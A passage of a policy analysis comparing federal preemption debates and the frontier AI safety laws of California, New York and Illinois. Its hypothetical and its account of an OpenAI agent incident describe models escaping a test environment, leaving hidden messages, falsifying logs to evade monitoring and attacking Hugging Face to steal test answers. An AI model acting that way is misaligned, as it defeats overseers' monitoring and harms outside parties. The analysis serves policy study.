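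Hagel concedes that a patchwork of badly designed laws can impede this work. He defends the states because they develop and refine policy while Washington does nothing. The American Security Project, a think tank on defense and foreign policy, also opposed the order. Its *U.S. National Security Risks with Artificial Intelligence* argues that the order would weaken oversight and accountability while the country faced threats from foreign adversaries.

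An August 2025 essay in War on the Rocks argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely spying on American AI companies, and that the federal government's light-touch policy leaves the most advanced research open to theft and sabotage. Secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. The risk of espionage is a strong argument for federal security requirements but a weaker one for keeping state laws, because requiring a company to publish a safety plan will not keep a foreign intelligence service out of its data center. The risk still counts against the claim that removing rules makes the country safer, since the moratorium on state laws would have done nothing about espionage either.

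The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published an economic argument that also concerns China. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that winning the AI race depends on a country's people using AI as well as on inventing it. She reports that 83% of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, against 39% in the United States. The Chinese government can order people to adopt AI, while American companies have to persuade them, and in one survey 81% of respondents said they would trust AI more readily if laws governed its use. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will later do. Dorsey's conclusion, which is close to Bullock's, is that Congress should pass federal standards first and preempt conflicting state laws afterward.

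Mehta also objects on diplomatic grounds. American companies face differing rules abroad too, and he argues that the United States cannot credibly ask other countries for a uniform approach while it has no AI law of its own. Hagel, Dorsey and Mehta all accept that American leadership in AI matters, and all three oppose overriding the states before federal rules exist. Belief in a race with China therefore does not settle whether to preempt state laws.

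### Where each side has an answer

The argument about 50 training runs is weaker against the laws that states have passed. A developer can write a safety plan, publish it and report an incident without retraining a model. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the few states debating rules for developers were mostly considering transparency requirements, and that no outlier state was about to set national policy. Colorado had passed broader duties but replaced them in May 2026 with a law based on notifying the people affected. LawAI expects the main state frontier safety laws to survive challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause.

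Supporters of preemption can reply that these facts describe only present laws, and that states may go further. The American Mind asks what would have happened if Newsom had signed a less cautious bill. If a state required a developer to change how it trains a model, Frazier's objection would apply in full. Some of his opponents, including Bullock, already accept part of it. Carnegie considers model development the strongest case for federal rules and security risks an obvious place for Congress to start.

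The argument from classified expertise is simpler to answer, because federal officials can test a model for its ability to help build weapons while California requires its developer to publish a safety plan. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC made the general point in December 2025, saying that Congress could set a national standard without taking away state authority. The federal government's better information is a reason for it to do the testing, and perhaps to make the final decisions about sensitive findings, but it is a reason for preemption only if a state requirement would expose a secret or contradict a federal instruction.

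The objection that the 2025 proposals put nothing in the place of state law is harder to answer. One answer is Frazier's constitutional argument that if states never had the authority to regulate frontier AI, a ban takes away nothing they were entitled to keep. That may be a sound view of the Constitution, but banning state rules without adopting federal ones does not protect the country from the danger Frazier describes, biological weapons built with AI.

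Another reply is that the moratorium was meant to be brief. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the May 2025 hearing that he wanted it to last "months, not years". Williams and Winters point out that the text he supported set it at ten years.

By 2026 many supporters had conceded the point. The fight over the moratorium ended in a consensus of "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). The think tank saw the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 as the first outline of such a framework. The recommendations sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" while leaving states their laws on fraud and child protection, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. *White House AI Framework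 Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) noted that they left some major issues untouched. By late November, the sponsors of the leading House bill were rewriting it to let stricter state rules stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The objection therefore applies fully to the moratorium but much less to the bills of late 2026.

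### Four tests

The stated reasons cannot settle the matter, because people on both sides appeal to national security. The two accounts do predict different conduct.

| Test | If preemption serves security | If preemption serves deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws do federal officials target? | Laws on the development of frontier models | AI laws of all kinds, especially those that cost companies most |
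| What replaces them? | Binding federal duties on testing, security and incidents | Nothing, a promise of later rules or a very light standard |
| Which agency gains power? | One that examines models or handles classified findings | One whose task is to challenge state laws |
| Who lobbied? | Defense and intelligence officials | AI companies, their investors and free-market groups |

The early evidence on which laws preemption would target suggests that its purpose is deregulation. The moratorium would have covered nearly every law written specifically for AI. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Adam Thierer, who works at the free-market R Street Institute, call for a national standard on the grounds that large Democratic states are imposing their will on everyone else. They single out rules on discrimination, pricing, hiring and chatbots, and the harms they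 cite are economic, including a forecast loss of 30,000 jobs from Colorado's law. Their essay mentions neither China nor national security. Frazier had earlier told Congress that AI development was a matter of national defense, so one person can hold both views and use whichever suits the audience.

The December order also reached well beyond frontier models. It asked the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Reason 2025). Butler says that no such state laws exist. Either way, the concern is political bias and has little to do with weapons. This test is limited because a broad ban would also remove frontier laws, and officials worried about security might support it for that reason alone.

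The most informative test is what replaces state law, since that affects what powers the government would have afterward. Even a light federal standard could serve security if it gave officials the results of dangerous capability tests or required companies to protect their models from theft. A detailed statute on copyright and child safety would do nothing for defense.

The December order gave new work only to civilian agencies. Butler lists the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. Commerce also houses CAISI, but the order directed the department to identify objectionable state laws and attach conditions to broadband money. The order gave no intelligence agency authority over a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) describes the order's purpose as intimidating states into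 dropping their laws. A litigation office in the Justice Department could help do that whatever the motive.

Lobbying is the easiest of the four to misread. The American Conservative called the planned order a major victory for the technology groups that had pushed for preemption, and Butler says that AI companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees in 2025. Frazier's testimony relies on industry sources at an important point, citing an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for the claim that rules on model development differ from rules on pork, and a submission by OpenAI for the burden of differing state laws. He also cites independent research on the cost and length of training runs, and an argument is no less sound because a company makes it. Lobbying shows who expects to gain from preemption, but not why a member of Congress voted for it, and security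 officials may make their case in private.

### Why deregulation is an awkward case of securitization

Under the Copenhagen School's definition, securitization requires a claim about survival that legitimizes exceptional measures. The moratorium's supporters made such a claim when they warned of defeat by China. But the moratorium would have given no official the power to inspect a model, classify a test result or stop a release. It would have left companies with fewer rules to obey, as airlines had after 1978, and nobody needed a threat to national survival to justify deregulating airlines. The Senate, the audience whose approval the measure needed, also struck it almost unanimously.

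A defender of the security account could reply that the moratorium was exceptional in how it treated the states. States ordinarily protect health and safety, and the moratorium would have stopped all fifty legislatures from regulating a new technology for up to a decade. If only fear of China could make that acceptable, the proposal broke with normal politics even though it created no new federal power. Bullock found no precedent for a ban of that breadth, which gives the reply some support. But Congress may lawfully preempt state law, and the House and Senate debated this ban in public. The reply is stronger for the executive order, because the president used lawsuits and funding conditions to seek what Congress had declined to enact.

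The defender could also say that in a race, freeing AI companies from regulation is itself a defense policy. The American Mind expects commercial AI companies' products to be used in warfare, so rules that delay those companies would also delay the armed forces. Deregulation and security would then be the same aim, and the tests based on agencies and replacement rules would wrongly count a sincere security policy as a favor to business. But a defender who argues this gives up the claim about who holds power, because decisions about frontier models would move from state legislatures to private companies, and security officials would have no more control than before.

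Another reply is that the administration may have meant to clear away state rules first and build federal security controls afterward. *The Trump Administration's AI Agenda*, from the law firm Steptoe, warned early on that the administration's dislike of "AI safety" did not mean less regulation everywhere, because national security law on AI was expanding. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models and then a national security memorandum, which the Arms Control Association described as a turn to a more "custodial" stance.

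The order of events fits this reply, but the June measures did not depend on preemption. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days that month. SB 53 was in force throughout. If federal officials could do that while state laws were in force, they had little need to remove those laws to gain control of the models.

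Deregulation could still lead to securitization unintentionally by leaving civilian agencies unprepared for a crisis, the danger Winter and Bullock described. A 2026 article in Lawfare identifies the intelligence agencies and the military as the easy fallback. Banning state rules without a federal civilian regulator in place would make securitization more likely, even if the ban's supporters only wanted to help companies grow.

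## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The state frontier laws amount to civilian oversight only if their text gives civilian officials the important information and the power to act on it. All three laws follow a template that California wrote in 2025. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to match, and Illinois adopted the template that summer and added yearly outside audits.

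### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by postponing part of the training. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

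The law is built around the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
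- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The thresholds are high enough that a thousand small frauds in separate incidents would not meet them, and discrimination by hiring software would not either.

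A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover how the company responds to incidents and protects unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

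California developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage the risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September. The law does not set a level of safety that the framework has to reach. But a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. This gives the published promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

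Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model.

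The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, so the law also requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

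A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
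- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone has been harmed. Under the first, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident, even though national security officials fear this kind of theft more than most other events. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier draft defined some kinds of incident more broadly, and legislators limited them to cases that cause harm.

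SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Employees outside these safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

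The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish transparency reports and report incidents.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated what developers do with their models as well as what they disclose. According to an earlier analysis by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a new state agency.

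After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. An early version of the bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Legislators then narrowed it further to address opponents' objections. They dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and made assessments of internal use confidential, whereas the earlier text would have required their publication.

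The opponents named in the committee's analysis were trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Anthropic supported the bill. Even the exemption for lawful federal activity appears in the list of concessions to opponents, though the committee did not record who asked for it. At least one of the bill's secrecy provisions, which could look like a sign of securitization to someone reading only the final text, came out of bargaining with industry.

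### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Its sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, presented it as a response to specific threats. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, his office cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

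The June version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to put safeguards in place against such a risk, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

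The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original article with a new one. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. It removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and the duty to put safeguards in place. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The new text contains no such right. An earlier New York State Senate draft had also included yearly audits, whistleblower protections and a duty to report stolen model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the final law has none of these.

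As amended, New York's RAISE Act is largely the same as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states, and the definition of catastrophic risk is the same. The wording differs slightly in that New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

New York is stricter in other respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, whichever comes first. A company therefore cannot delay its report until it finishes a long internal investigation. Large developers also need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas a California developer can set its own schedule.

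The bigger difference is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The office receives the reports, and large developers pay its costs. It can write rules to implement the law, and it may consider requiring further reports, including information about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes's office presented the new office as one of the main ways New York goes beyond California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, also describes parts of the law as a marked departure from California's.

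A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contact persons, which it must renew every two years. The requirement works more like a company register than a license, because the law gives the office that receives the statements no grounds for rejecting one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

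### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Republicans and Democrats both sponsored it. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains the law to constituents without criticizing it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, saying it made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

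The Illinois legislature passed the bill shortly before President Trump's June 2 order on federal review of frontier models. Governor Pritzker signed it a month after that order and more than three weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Illinois thus completed its law after the federal security measures began, but this is only modest evidence against the securitization claim because those measures did not require states to stop legislating.

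The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework until a year later. It combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, penalties and disclosure statements. Illinois requires developers to renew these statements every year and to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable.

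Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has met its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

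Auditors can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises or forbidding them to take notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and material that affects national security.

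The auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the model, so a company that carefully followed a weak framework could pass. An auditor could still discover that a company had skipped an assessment it had promised. California officials might learn of such a lapse only from a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

### The laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
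|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
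| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Potentially the whole act, if the federal rule also requires audits |
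| Exemption for conflicts with federal contracts | Yes | No | No |

Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while another legal analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes an emerging common model. These three laws are closer to a common model. Their definitions and most of the required contents match, so a developer can write one framework and one transparency report for all of them. It will still have to use different forms and meet different deadlines when reporting incidents, and it will need an auditor for Illinois. Reporting every incident to all three states within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in each.

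### Who receives the information and who can see it

No military or intelligence agency administers any of the three laws. Incident reports go to an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York, and a civilian agency in Illinois that combines emergency management with homeland security. The June 2025 version of New York's law would have sent them to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, but the amendment sent them to the financial regulator instead.

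Only a state's attorney general can seek the main penalties, and must do so in court. New York and Illinois officials can also impose the $1,000 daily fine for a missing disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. These are ordinary methods of civilian regulation, and they let a company see the case against it and answer it in public.

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, the lists of registered developers in New York and Illinois, and the redacted audits in Illinois. It cannot read incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, which all three states exempt from their public records laws. California and Illinois also limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know", a phrase also used in handling classified documents. California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public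 safety or hamper the response to an incident.

The laws' confidentiality provisions deserve some suspicion, because secrecy is one of the usual marks of securitization, but they are much weaker than federal classification. California officials can send an incident report to the legislature and the governor, and whistleblowers can take their concerns to the attorney general. Each state must also publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents or send it to its elected leaders. The first is due in California in January 2027, in New York in January 2028 and in Illinois by January 2029. Legislators will be able to see from these reports how many incidents occurred and perhaps what kind, but they may not be able to tell which company was responsible.

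Developers also decide much of what stays secret. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. None of the laws requires a security agency to approve a redaction made for national security, and none gives state officials a routine way to check whether it was justified. A company could use the national security exception to hide something merely embarrassing, though it could be sued for an unnecessary redaction.

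The laws are weakest in the powers they give officials to act on the information they receive. None lets officials stop a company from training a model or order it to withdraw one. New York and Illinois use ordinary legislation to register the largest developers and, to a degree, monitor them, but neither state has the full control over models that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought would require securitization.

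### Clauses that defer to the federal government

All three definitions of catastrophic risk exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer does not have to assess the danger that the armed forces will lawfully use its model in a cyberattack, even if the attack could kill many people. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, contains the same exclusion.

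The exclusion leaves some incidents involving the federal government covered. It is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, even if it does not meet that definition. If a model escaped its operators' control at a military base and injured someone, the text would appear to require a report, at least where no federal law prevented one. The word "lawful" also leaves room for dispute about federal activity that broke the law.

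California exempts developers wherever SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between them and a federal agency. New York and Illinois have no such clause. If a contract with the Defense Department required a company to keep a test result secret, the company would not have to disclose it under California's law. In the other two states, it would have to disclose the result unless a federal law overrode the state one. The California exemption leaves the company's other duties in place, but it allows a federal agency and a company to narrow a state law through a contract the public might never see.

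The laws also let developers follow federal rules in place of state ones. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard meets California's reporting duties by doing so, and violates California law if it fails to. The federal standard does not have to require any report to California.

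New York copied this arrangement but requires a developer that uses the federal route to send each incident report to the state at the same time as to federal authorities. New York would thus keep receiving information that California might lose.

Illinois's SB 315 gives developers more relief but sets stricter conditions for the federal rule. A company that follows a designated federal standard can satisfy the entire act, including the duty to publish a framework, to the extent that it complies with that standard. The federal rule must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so voluntary federal testing would not be enough. An alternative bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have stopped applying as soon as federal rules overlapped with it. SB 315 has no such clause, so state officials must first compare the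 federal rule with their own law.

None of these clauses requires the federal recipient to be a civilian agency. If Congress or the president created a qualifying reporting system under the National Security Agency, California could choose to accept it, and reports on frontier models would then go to an intelligence agency without any change to SB 53. California would have to end the arrangement if the federal standard fell below its own.

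The laws also allow states to share the information they receive, but do not require it. California and Illinois officials can send incident reports to the federal government, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities, and may choose whether to weigh those risks. The state laws do not require federal officials to give the states the results of federal tests, and a state legislature could not impose such a duty.

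When California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year to the definitions of terms such as "frontier model," it must align them with any definition in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

These clauses fit the coexistence reading better than the counter-evidence reading. The legislatures regulated companies without trying to regulate the national security state. They expected the federal government to use frontier models for its own purposes and perhaps to build a stronger reporting system, and they left room for both.

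### One incident under three laws

A hypothetical AI company in San Francisco has yearly revenue of $2 billion and uses an unreleased frontier model to write software. Engineers at its New York and Chicago offices also use the model. The New York office matters because that state's law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, the engineers discover that the model has been altering the logs that the company's monitoring software reads. It did this to hide that it had copied passwords for the company's computing cluster. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and nobody has been hurt. The engineers conclude that the model could have used the passwords to run copies of itself outside the company's control, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

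That conclusion makes the deception a critical safety incident in all three states. The company must report it by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9, to New York's Department of Financial Services and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It has until March 21 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Each report can consist of the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. If the company had decided that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, it would not have had to report it, and the states would probably not have learned of it unless an employee came forward.

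If the passwords had also opened a hospital's systems and put patients in immediate danger, the company would have had to warn an appropriate authority, such as the local police or the FBI, by Tuesday morning. A federal agency might therefore receive the most urgent information before any of the three state offices.

State officials must review the reports and may forward them to Washington, but they cannot order the company to stop using the model. New York's office could write a rule requiring companies to provide more information after incidents, but that would take time. The company's next quarterly summaries to the states would have to cover any assessment it made of the risk. In Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company had followed the incident procedures in its own framework, though the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the act from the duties the auditor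 examines. The public might first learn of the case almost ten months later, from the states' yearly reports in January 2029, which would not name the company.

If the company instead hides the incident and then falsely announces that its monitoring has worked perfectly, and the courts treat these as two violations, it could owe at most $2 million in California, $4 million in New York and $4 million in Illinois. The total of $10 million is 0.5% of its yearly revenue. A company with the same model but only $200 million in revenue would also have to report the incident, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws would not apply to it.

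Suppose the company was using the model under a Defense Department contract that forbade it to disclose security failures. California's law would not apply to the extent that it conflicted with the contract. New York and Illinois would still require a report unless the company could show that federal law overrode theirs. If California had also designated a federal reporting standard, the company could report to the federal agency in charge of that standard instead of to the state, and California might have no record of the incident.

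## How state oversight has worked in practice

SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws in force, so most of the evidence about state oversight in practice comes from California. As of early December 2026, there was no penalty on record under the law. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers that summer, state officials said SB 53 did not require a report. California later sued OpenAI under an older consumer protection law, and Governor Newsom's administration published plans for much stricter rules.

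### Frameworks and reports since January

SB 53's heaviest duties may have applied to only one company at first. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large enough to owe the state a published safety framework. California keeps no register of developers, and companies do not always announce how much computing power they used, so someone checking whether every large developer had published a framework could not be sure which companies to look up.

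Companies had been publishing similar documents voluntarily, as Winter and Bullock observed, so a framework that appeared in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything. Whether companies follow their frameworks matters more. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, warned that the state would have no systematic way to check and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

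Seven months after SB 53 took effect, the California legislature could not tell whether companies were complying with it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She was not accusing any company of a violation. But her committee had examined the bill before it passed, and if it could not judge compliance, the public was unlikely to be able to.

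The number of incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has received is also hard to establish, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymized yearly summary is not due until January 2027. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, which suggests that legislators expected few reports at first.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more visibly active, though on other matters. In February he said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January because its chatbot, Grok, was producing sexual images of people without their consent. SB 53 does not cover that harm, but the case gave state lawyers practice in investigating an AI company.

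### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on research models working as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, which they had no permission to use. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, found that the agents left one another secret messages on a message board and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, in effect to steal the answers to the test.

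OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Anthropic and Meta announced similar breakouts days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, journalists connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website.

OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate, and much of the detail comes from their report. They could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 53, praised the report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. A state investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits.

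### The words that left the incident out

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the hack resembled each of them in some way.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Words that stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Agents broke into an outside company's servers | The access must result in death or bodily injury |
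| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Agents escaped their test environment | The loss of control must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents hid messages and falsified logs | The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

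The requirement of physical harm rules out the first and third kinds, and the attack fell far short of the thresholds in the second. The fourth is open to argument. It has an exception for evaluations, but only for those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and they deceived OpenAI by hiding their activity from it.

If the exception did not apply, OpenAI's duty to report depended on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack and falsifying their logs is fairly good evidence that it did. OpenAI could answer that nobody was hurt and that the agents were only trying to pass a test. SB 53 leaves the initial judgment to the developer, and in this case the state agreed that no report was due, though a court might read the clause differently.

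A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins at an AI company, but less convincing when the company's own models escape and attack somebody else, since loss of control is one of the dangers the law names.

The gap was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, legislators narrowed the list of incidents in 2025 to meet opponents' objections. Legislators also made the list harder to fix. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, only the legislature can change them.

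On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

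OpenAI's wording would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that falsified logs and escaped their test environment without threatening an outside organization. An early warning is more useful than a report after the attack. If California had required a report on May's irregular activity within the usual 15 days, it would have been due by June 15 even if OpenAI had discovered the activity on May 31. That is before the period that METR and Redwood studied. A duty that applies only when outsiders are at risk might not have required that report.

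### The dispute over the vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that critics had called the dangers science fiction, but the summer had vindicated him: "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". He believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. Calvin said the older bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further steps against loss of control.

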